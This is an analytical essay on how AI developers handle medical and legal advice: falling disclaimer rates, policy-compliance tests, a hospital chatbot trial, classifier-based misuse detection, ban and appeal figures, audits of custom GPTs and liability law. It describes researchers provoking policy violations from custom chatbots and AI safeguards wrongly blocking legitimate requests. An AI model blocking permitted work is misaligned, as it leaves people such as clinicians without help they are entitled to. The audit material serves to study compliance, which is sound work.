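### The decline of the medical disclaimer

The simplest way to check whether models remain cautious is to count disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, divided equally among five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models each question three times and searched the replies for statements such as "I am not qualified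 to give medical advice".

| Year of the model's release | Models tested | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, produced no disclaimers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in replies about drug safety (2.5 per cent) and emergencies (4.8 per cent), where a wrong answer can cause harm within hours.

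Disclaimers did become rarer, but less steadily than the yearly averages suggest. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which attached a disclaimer to 57.2 per cent of its replies. If the nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3 per cent, so most developers had nearly abandoned disclaimers by 2024.

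Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, added a disclaimer to 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10 per cent, so the share probably fell by about half.

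The definition of a disclaimer matters even more, because the study counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. It did not count advice to see a doctor. A reply that read "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now" would have counted as having no disclaimer, although in an emergency it is far more useful than a reminder that it came from an AI. The study therefore shows that models stopped describing their own limits, but it doesn't show whether they also stopped sending people to doctors.

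The researchers used the models through the API, as an operator would. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy allowed tailored medical advice only if a qualified professional reviewed it and the operator disclosed the use of AI and its potential limitations. A clinic that relied on the model to make this disclosure would usually have broken the policy without noticing.

### Scores against written rules

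*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports tests, run in May and June 2025, of 20 commercial models against ten written policies. One policy barred models from giving medical, psychological, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer, and from making specific, high-stakes recommendations "as if you were a licensed expert". Software turned each policy into 25 questions designed to provoke a violation, and an AI rater marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

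On professional advice, the models gave a safe reply 53.8 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 20 to 90 per cent. On malicious use, which covered phishing, scams and similar requests, the average was 91.8 per cent. The models were much better at refusing to help with deliberate misuse than at avoiding answers that lead to harm when the user asks in good faith. A request for a phishing email is easy to recognise and should be declined, but there is no standard response to a question about a lump.

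These scores are weak evidence of compliance with any real usage policy. Contreras wrote the ten policies himself, drawing partly on the developers' own, and his company makes the testing software. His rule fails any answer without a disclaimer, even a correct one, and can pass a wrong answer that has a disclaimer and avoids sounding like an expert. He also discarded five of the 25 questions on professional advice because the rater had scored the replies inconsistently. In one, someone who had found a lump wanted a diagnosis, and in another, someone asked whether to go ahead with a lawsuit. Removing the five made the scores more reliable but left out the questions on which people most need to know how a model behaves.

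Contreras ran his test only weeks after Sharma and colleagues finished theirs. About half of the replies in his test met his rule, but under Sharma and colleagues' rule, hardly any of the newest models' replies contained a disclaimer. The two tests used different questions and models, but the results most likely differed because Contreras's rater accepted milder wording, such as a suggestion to consult a professional.

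*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. In its main comparison, a company's own model answered the questions and also judged the answers against that company's published guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79 per cent of the time on average, but scored lower on the rule about regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution at the time. A model may be lenient with its own answers, so the lower score on regulated advice is stronger evidence than the high averages.

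In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test suite for this purpose, and Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes it. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the same words from OpenAI a year later.

### Caution that leans one way

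A cautious answer may not be neutral. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly gave some of them access to a medical chatbot before their visit. Throughout, these patients saw on-screen reminders that the chatbot did not replace professional advice.

Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Usually the chatbot, rather than the patient, brought up treatment. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4 per cent of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 58.9 per cent of its replies. It attached a warning to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8 per cent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time.

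The researchers then sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without a caution in 92 to 99 per cent of mentions, but did so for medicines in only 10 to 56 per cent. This evidence is more recent than either study of disclaimers, but developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, three months after the paper appeared.

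The advice changed how often patients received prescriptions and tests at the hospital. Among 11,666 completed visits, patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a base of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it. If the whole effect came from these users, it was about six times as large for them, or 27 points for prescriptions (4.6 ÷ 0.17). The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere.

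Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to liability. A patient harmed by a drug might blame the developer whose model recommended it, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They argue that models would not differ so much in how often they are cautious about medicines if their caution came from a neutral reading of the medical evidence.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A good doctor who couldn't examine a patient would also suggest tests before drugs and be wary of antibiotics. Some of the variation between models comes from phrasing. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, which the researchers counted as a recommendation without a caution. Identifying the cause would require training two versions of a model that differed only in their guidelines on advice, which only developers could easily do.

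It is also unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so prescribing fewer antibiotics may be an improvement, and patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks. But the researchers couldn't rule out that some patients went without drugs they needed. In a survey that 13 per cent of patients answered, those with access were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

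### Who gains and who loses from cautious answers

Telling someone to consult a lawyer helps only if they can get one. A tenant with ten days to respond to an eviction notice may not find a lawyer she can afford before the deadline, and the referral then gives her no help. Patients at the Sichuan hospital had no family doctor to ask, and their consultations lasted about nine minutes. Many people already manage without professionals. According to Shah and Levy (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil courts. For people without professional help, the alternative to an AI's answer is often a search engine or a guess.

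Sharma and colleagues argue for more caution. They want a disclaimer in every medical reply, worded to suit the seriousness of the question, because people may mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved. They found that the models that read medical images most accurately tended to include the fewest disclaimers. This is a safety concern because people have good reason to trust an accurate model and so are less likely to notice its occasional mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that a large majority of users follow personal advice from chatbots even when the stakes are high.

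Both arguments have merit, but a standard disclaimer on every reply would not help either group much. Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 99 per cent of its replies about test results. A patient can't use a warning that appears on nearly every answer to work out which answers to doubt, and she will probably stop reading it. The warning doesn't help the tenant either, because she already knows she isn't talking to a lawyer.

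Specific caution is more useful than a general disclaimer because it gives people something to act on and makes mistakes easier to spot. A model asked about the eviction notice could give the usual notice period, name the exceptions that would change the answer, ask which of them apply, and say when the tenant has to reply to the court and where she might get free help. A model asked about ibuprofen could say that it can be dangerous for people with kidney disease and ask whether the person has any. Such replies also come much closer to tailored advice than a disclaimer does, so an operator that trained its chatbot to answer this well would be more likely to need a professional to check the answers.

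## How violations are detected and punished

A clinic that skips professional review of its chatbot's advice breaks the usage policy, and so does a fraudster who has a model write advertisements for a fake cure. Developers are much more likely to catch the fraudster, because his request shows what he is doing. The clinic's conversations can look the same whether or not a professional reviews the advice.

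### From a flag to an appeal

Suppose a man asks Claude to invent testimonials from patients whose cancer disappeared after they took his herbal drops. Anthropic uses classifiers to check conversations automatically as they happen. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes these classifiers as Claude models instructed or trained to detect specific types of violation. Several can run at once, so one might check for fraud, such as the fake testimonials, while another checks for encouragement of self-harm.

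If a classifier flags the man's request, a real-time safeguard may block the reply, and a person may look at the conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar process, in which automated tools and user reports produce flags that staff "may review". OpenAI doesn't promise that someone will read every flagged conversation before it acts.

Anthropic can then warn the man, slow down his requests, limit his access, suspend him or close his account permanently. OpenAI has similar sanctions and can also remove a custom chatbot from its store. It considers how serious the violation is, whether the person has broken the rules before and what the law requires.

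Businesses that use the API can receive warnings because of what their users type. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* links these warnings to violation thresholds, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports that the company counts violations across the whole account. A supplier that runs chatbots for 40 clinics from one account could therefore receive a warning because of what patients at one clinic type.

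In November 2026, Anthropic lowered its threshold for acting on violations. Rijo compared the old and new wording and found that the company could previously impose sanctions if it "learn[ed]" of a violation, but now needs only to "suspect" one. Anthropic added warnings and limits to the listed sanctions at the same time. Suspicion seems enough to justify a warning, which does the recipient little harm, but the policy sets no higher standard for closing an account. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, which at least implies that it should have good grounds.

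In the new policy, Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards stop some legitimate requests, so a blocked request is not necessarily a violation. The old policy stated that Anthropic might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", so a nurse at a poison centre whose question about fatal doses was blocked might have concluded that she had broken the rules.

Anthropic's current *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users that they can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, after which the company's Safeguards team can investigate. It also warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* says that account holders who think a warning was a mistake can use the link in the warning email. If a clinic's chatbot has stopped working because of a ban, a successful appeal may come too late to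 prevent much of the damage.

### What a conversation can't show

Fake testimonials are a violation regardless of what the user does next, but whether a clinic breaks Anthropic's high-risk rules depends on what its staff do after the model answers.

Even a classifier that recognised diagnoses perfectly couldn't detect whether a nurse had checked them. Suppose 70 per cent of clinics have a nurse check every diagnosis and 30 per cent don't, and that both groups send Claude similar requests. If the classifier finds a diagnosis in a clinic's traffic, the chance that nobody checked it is still 30 per cent.

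Traffic sometimes contains clues that could help a developer find live chatbots with no review at all. If a patient replies eight seconds after the model recommends a dose, a nurse very probably didn't read the recommendation first. An operator might also tell the model in the system prompt that it is talking directly to patients. These clues wouldn't show whether a nurse read a draft carefully, or whether a clinic's software sent a batch of letters without showing them to anyone.

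Developers therefore mostly have to rely on operators' word. A clinic promises to follow the policy when it accepts the contract, but Anthropic doesn't list keeping records of reviews, or sending them to the company, among its high-risk requirements. A clinic that ignored the requirements could have given Anthropic the same assurances as one that followed them.

An audit would provide better evidence. The developer or an independent auditor could choose messages at random and ask the clinic to show who approved each one and when. If the clinic had skipped review for one message in ten, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one unreviewed message (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor could also look for signs of careless approval, such as a nurse who approved 200 messages in ten minutes. But audits cost money, and a clinic that expected one could make up the records.

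Complaints take fewer resources, but someone has to notice the problem and know where to report it. A patient rarely knows whether a nurse read her message. Even if she suspects that nobody did, she may not know which developer to tell, because Anthropic lets operators disclose that they use AI without naming the developer or the model. The clinic's staff are in a better position to complain, but a nurse who reports her employer may risk her job.

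Complaints also have to reach someone who acts on them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025 with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, its researchers reported 20 harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders and received one reply within two weeks, which didn't identify the report it concerned. The test was small and used a single account, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. Still, a patient who received so little response would have no reason to think reporting a clinic was worthwhile.

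### Rare violations and false alarms

Even when a conversation visibly breaks the rules, it can be hard to find among millions of innocent ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002 per cent of them, or roughly five, contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

At this rate, 10 million conversations would include 200 violations. Assume that a classifier catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent conversations. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of Anthropic's system. The classifier would produce these results:

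| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the election rules | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Did not break them | about 10,000 | about 9,989,800 | 9,999,800 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be correct, although the classifier makes the right decision about 99.9 per cent of the time. In general, if p is the share of conversations that break the rules, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

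p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When violations are this rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would add 10 correct flags, while cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,000 wrong ones.

A company that closed an account after every flag would ban more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one. Staff could read the flagged conversations first, but at three minutes each this would take about 510 hours. A second automated check could reduce the work. If it kept 95 per cent of the real violations and 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 180 real violations and 500 false alarms would remain, and staff could read them all in 34 hours. The second check would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first, such as confusing satire with disinformation.

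The estimate of 0.002 per cent is based on only about five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.005 per cent. Even at the top of this range, fewer than 5 per cent of the classifier's flags would be correct. The rate may also change. In October, 0.51 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which also reports that misuse remained rare. If violations had become ten times as common, about 16 per cent of flags would have been correct.

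The assumed false alarm rate may also be too high. A method that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of conversations would have flagged about 250 innocent ones in Anthropic's sample, yet the company reported only about five violations in total. Either its analysis was far more precise than the classifier in the example, or someone checked the results. A company can more easily carry out a slow, careful analysis of a sample than of every conversation on its service.

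Rarity is probably less of a problem for the high-risk rules, because medical questions are common and many operators may be skipping review. A developer wouldn't necessarily have to search through thousands of innocent cases to come across a violation, but recognising it is difficult.

### When the threat of a ban deters

For someone who weighs costs and benefits, a sanction deters a violation if

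chance of detection × cost of the sanction > gain from the violation.

Suppose a company supplies hospitals with a chatbot built on Claude and would save $300,000 a year by not paying nurses to check the chatbot's advice. Losing access to Claude would cost the company $3 million in lost contracts and in rebuilding the product on another model. The threat of a ban deters the company only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 10 per cent a year. If Anthropic has only a 1 per cent chance of finding out, the expected cost of skipping review is $30,000 a year, a tenth of what the company would save.

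A harsher sanction would not help much, because at a 1 per cent chance of detection it would have to cost the supplier more than $30 million to deter violations. Audits could be more effective. If they raised the chance of detection to 15 per cent, the expected cost of a violation would be $450,000, and paying the nurses would be cheaper.

The supplier might also doubt that Anthropic would impose the full sanction, because cutting off the supplier's access would take the chatbot away from all its hospitals, including any that check the advice themselves. A warning would be less disruptive, but the prospect of only a warning would do little to deter the supplier. But Klyman expects corporate users to be averse to legal risk, and a business like that might comply even if its expected loss from a violation were smaller than the gain.

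The result is different for someone with a free account. If the man selling herbal drops expects to earn $50 from his testimonials and can replace a lost account with $2 worth of effort, a ban won't deter him even if Anthropic is certain to catch him. Anthropic prohibits banned users from opening new accounts, but this helps only if it can recognise them. A real-time safeguard can do more because it stops him from getting the testimonials he expects to profit from.

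The threat of a ban can't deter a clinic manager who has never read the policy, but she would at least learn about the requirement from a warning.

### Published counts of bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The latest figures cover January to June 2026, and the company published comparable figures for earlier periods. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which cites the company's January 2026 transparency page.

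| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic published the figures without explaining the increase or breaking them down by rule. They include bans for breaking other terms or using Claude from unsupported countries, as well as for breaking the usage policy, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic became stricter, more people misused Claude, or someone registered a very large number of fake accounts.

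The success rate of appeals also rose, from about 3 to 11 per cent. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. Some successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate because only about 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed. The 42,000 overturned bans amount to about 0.4 per cent of the total. If the users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably well below this, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal than the owner of a thousand fake accounts. But some innocent users presumably gave up or opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

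Appeals succeed more often on European online platforms than at Anthropic. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of 165 million contested moderation decisions. These include decisions to remove a post or make it less visible, so they are only loosely comparable to account bans. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to correct them.

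OpenAI's European figures are difficult to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and counts each action against the same piece of content separately. The report covers ChatGPT, custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. Anthropic's European report is also limited, covering only certain features of Claude.ai. Neither report covers a chatbot that a clinic builds through an API.

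The most detailed figures concern child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States from January to June 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. In 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, the company had matched the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image to a database of known material. This method works because the image itself is illegal, so it can't be used to detect a diagnosis that nobody reviewed.

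### Sanctions against medical and legal operators

None of these figures identifies a clinic, law firm or insurer that lost access for skipping professional review, and no such sanction appears to be public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model). Medical and legal advice is not among them. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample of its enforcement.

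OpenAI has banned accounts that posed as law firms. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that they were among the accounts in a February 2026 threat report. This was deliberate fraud, which is a different problem from a real law firm sending a client unreviewed advice.

Developers may have warned or suspended medical and legal operators privately. They have reasons not to publicise such cases, including their customers' confidentiality. But a sanction that nobody hears about can't deter other operators, who may reasonably conclude that the chance of detection is close to zero. Publishing anonymous counts, such as the number of operators sanctioned for skipping required review, would make the threat of sanctions more credible.

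### Audits of custom chatbots

Outside researchers have found many violations among custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users configure with their own instructions and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI uses automated and manual checks to review each GPT before it is published.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 of them. Their software found chatbots in the store, wrote questions based on each one's description and the relevant rule, sent the questions and recorded the answers. Another model then judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. It agreed closely with human judges on a test set, with an F1 score of 0.975. (The F1 score takes both missed violations and false alarms into account, and 1 is perfect.)

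Rodriguez and colleagues found that 58.7 per cent of the chatbots they tested gave at least one answer that broke the policy. They designed their questions to provoke violations and failed a chatbot for a single bad answer, so the figure doesn't mean that chatbots broke the policy in most conversations. They tested only romantic companions, cybersecurity assistants and academic helpers. They note that OpenAI's policies also restricted certain legal and medical advice, but they didn't test this, so the result can't be applied to health or legal chatbots.

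Rodriguez and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models the chatbots ran on, their questions. Most violations came from the models themselves, and customisation tended to make existing weaknesses worse. Removing a chatbot from the store would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because users could get similar answers from ChatGPT. It also seems unfair to punish a chatbot's builder for behaviour that came mainly from OpenAI's model.

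The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the study's findings led to the removal of some of the offending chatbots. Independent testing can thus lead to enforcement where the developer's own review did not.

A broader survey found a much smaller share of problem chatbots. *GPTracker* (2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months and, using automated scoring and human review, identified 2,051 (about 0.3 per cent) as misused. The two results are compatible because Rodriguez and colleagues chose categories in which they expected violations and deliberately tried to provoke them. *GPTracker* recorded only 28,464 conversations, so it can't have tested most of the chatbots it collected, and 0.3 per cent is best treated as a minimum.

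Neither audit could have shown whether a clinic follows the rules on review. A researcher could ask a clinic's chatbot for a diagnosis and time the reply, but would learn nothing about letters the clinic writes with the same model.

### Resellers, cloud companies and open weights

Enforcement is harder when operators reach a developer's models through another company. If a reseller sends requests from 500 businesses through one account, the developer may not be able to tell which business broke the rules, and closing the account would cut off the other 499 as well. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI requires platforms that give others direct access to its models to get its approval, which lets it ask how they will deal with violations.

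Cloud companies are authorised, but they may not be well placed to enforce a developer's rules. Klyman points out that in 2024 Amazon's cloud distributed models from seven developers, each with its own policy. To enforce them all, Amazon would need separate systems and enough expertise to apply rules stricter than its own. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built such systems. They could instead apply the strictest version of each rule to every model, but then a customer using a permissive developer's model would have to obey restrictions the developer never imposed.

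The developer can monitor conversations itself only if it receives them, as Anthropic does for two Claude models on Google Cloud. A hospital that chose a cloud company partly to keep its data in one place then has to trust two companies with that data.

The developer of an open-weight model usually has no account to close and no traffic to monitor. A licence can require users to pass its restrictions on to others, but Klyman cites an argument that this doesn't work well in practice, because the person who receives the licence has no duty to enforce it against the next user, and the developer can't sue that user for breaking it. For example, if a software company adapts an open model and sells it to a clinic that ignores the restrictions, the developer may have no claim against the clinic.

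### Verified access

Developers can vet some customers before giving them access, so that they rely less on catching misuse afterwards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on work such as searching for vulnerabilities, which can help an attacker as well as a hospital protecting its records. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers adjusted safeguards for work in biology.

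Verification can help reduce false alarms because it adds information that the conversation lacks. A request to find a weakness in a hospital's network looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the hospital's own security team. If Anthropic has confirmed that the applicant works for the hospital, it has much less reason to block the request.

A similar programme could help enforce the rules on professional review. Before a clinic offered medical advice through its chatbot, it could show the developer its approval queue and its nurses' licences. Neither of the two programmes named in Anthropic's policy includes such a check. The new programme would bring back some of the advance approval that OpenAI abandoned in 2022, and some of the delay, but only for operators whose mistakes could seriously hurt people.

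Verification can't detect later changes. A clinic could pass in January and stop paying for nurses in March, so the developer would still need occasional audits.

### Costs to privacy and research

Stricter monitoring also means that staff read more innocent people's conversations. In the election example, staff who reviewed every flag would read about 10,000 conversations that broke no rule. Some of these might reveal political opinions, and similar checks on medical conversations could expose a pregnancy or a psychiatric diagnosis. Klyman warns that close monitoring could lead to privacy breaches if companies don't protect the data properly.

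Health and legal conversations are among the most private that people have with AI, and reading them reveals little about whether a professional reviewed the advice. Checking a clinic's approval records would intrude less, because an auditor could often see that a nurse had approved a message, and how long she took, without reading what the patient wrote.

Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential, which protects patients but limits what outsiders can learn. In 2026 it ran a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how people use Claude. Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each group but excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. Most clinics and law firms that build products on Claude would be excluded, so the pilot couldn't show how such operators behave.

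Rules against misuse can also discourage the researchers who look for it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards without permission. A researcher who tests a health chatbot with dangerous questions could look much like a malicious user and lose her account. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with usage policies, which found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers.

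Both companies have reasons for these rules, since an attacker who is caught could otherwise claim to be doing research. Anthropic also offers authorised routes, including rewards for people who find weaknesses in its classifiers, free credits for researchers, and tests with outside experts on subjects its policy covers. But the developer still decides who may test its models and on what terms. Researchers who want to measure how often medical chatbots break the rules might reasonably hesitate to ask a company for permission when the results could embarrass it.

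Rodriguez and colleagues reported the violations they found to OpenAI. Under the current ban on unsolicited testing, a team that repeated their study with medical and legal chatbots without OpenAI's agreement would risk losing its accounts. A formal exemption could protect researchers who register in advance, avoid real patients' data and report their findings privately before publishing them.

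## Liability and regulation when a policy is broken

If Anthropic closes the account of a clinic that skipped professional review, that doesn't compensate a patient who took the wrong dose. She has to sue for compensation, and the clinic is fined only if a regulator takes action. The usage policy can matter in both the lawsuit and the regulator's case, often because the developer relies on it as a defence.

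### How the terms move responsibility

Developers shift responsibility to their customers with three kinds of clause. Usage policy rules put customers who break them in breach of contract. Disclaimers warn against relying on the output, which weakens the claim of anyone who did. Indemnities require the customer to cover the developer's legal costs and damages.

Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay $500,000 to a patient harmed by a clinic's unreviewed chatbot. The indemnity lets Anthropic recover the money from the clinic. It doesn't reduce what the patient can claim, because she never agreed to it, and it is worth little if the clinic is bankrupt. Meta's Llama licences go further. Klyman quotes a clause that makes users indemnify Meta against any outside claim "arising out of or related to" their use, so a clinic could owe Meta money even if it had followed every rule.

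Disclaimers also make malpractice claims harder. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that suing for malpractice requires "some kind of a contract" in which the other side agrees to give legal advice, and OpenAI states the opposite in its terms. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, suggested that if a user sued OpenAI for malpractice, the company could countersue for breach of its terms. That threat is weaker under the 2026 wording, which restricts only people who offer tools to others. Roberts also doubted whether the shift in liability would be a "sufficient" defence.

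Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but they think the companies should be responsible for the results, because they design products that imitate the language of doctors and lawyers and then profit when people ask for advice. They cite research from the University of British Columbia in which users often found chatbots more "convincing and pleasant to deal with" than professionals. If that is right, the chatbots' manner encourages users to ignore the warning in the terms of use.

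Klyman compares usage policies with the content rules of social media companies, which blame users for harmful posts even though the companies' own algorithms spread them. He doubts that usage policies do much to change how the average person behaves.

People often argue that those closest to a decision can supervise it best. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". Baker Donelson advises health organisations to have a licensed provider oversee or review every clinical interaction involving AI.

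Who is best placed to catch an error depends on the error. If a model recommends the standard dose of a painkiller to someone with kidney disease, the clinic can catch the mistake by checking the patient's record, which the developer doesn't have. If the model gets the standard dose itself wrong, the developer can correct it once for everyone, while each clinic would have to notice it separately. The argument that the organisation using the model is best placed to catch its errors is therefore convincing for many errors at clinics and law firms. It is much weaker for a woman asking about her tablets at home, where only she and the developer can check the answer.

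### Intended use in American device law

A product's stated purpose can also determine whether it needs a regulator's approval. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence of safety for many such devices before they go on sale. OpenAI's statement that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness is therefore both a warning to users and an argument that ChatGPT is not a medical device.

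The FDA doesn't have to accept that argument. Its regulations define intended use by the seller's objective intent, which the agency can infer from advertising, product design and the circumstances of sale. The launch of ChatGPT Health, which Davidson and colleagues found hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, could be part of that evidence. Promoting a health product doesn't by itself make it a device, since it might only explain medical terms or help someone prepare for an appointment. But the more a company invites people to connect their records and ask for a diagnosis, the less a sentence in the service terms will count.

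An operator's intended use for a model can differ from the developer's. If an operator advertises a chatbot that tells patients whether they have shingles, it may be selling a medical device, even though the developer offers the underlying model for general purposes.

A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

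- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

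A tool that drafts advice for a nurse and shows her the guideline it is based on could meet all four criteria. A chatbot that gives the same advice directly to a patient fails the third criterion, because the patient isn't a health professional. Device law therefore gives operators a reason to put a professional between the model and the patient, much as Anthropic's review rule requires.

The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, made the exemption easier to use. The 2022 version excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible, because few doctors want a list of five antibiotics when a guideline recommends one. But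 more software will now reach doctors without a regulator having tested it, which makes the doctor's own check more important. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists could see the sources behind each recommendation and still accepted most of the wrong ones.

Only the federal government can enforce the device law. A patient can report a product to the FDA, but to get compensation she has to sue under state law, for example for negligence.

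### Excluding high-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, who must manage its risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight and assess it before sale. An annex lists high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit, pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Medical software usually qualifies under a separate rule, which covers medical devices that an outside body must assess. Anthropic counts advising a tenant on her rights as high-risk, but the Act's list doesn't include it.

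ChatGPT can rank job applicants, but the EU AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer whose policy excludes hiring therefore has a good argument that its chatbot is not a high-risk hiring system, provided its sales staff don't demonstrate it to recruiters.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The developer would normally have to give the employer technical information, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have to document the system without the developer's help.

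A policy has this effect only if it actually excludes the use. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow employers to rank applicants with their models as long as someone reviews the result, so neither company could easily claim to have excluded this use. A developer that wanted the full benefit of Article 25 would have to ban all use in hiring, and would lose customers as a result. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to write broader bans than safety requires and to enforce them no more than they have to.

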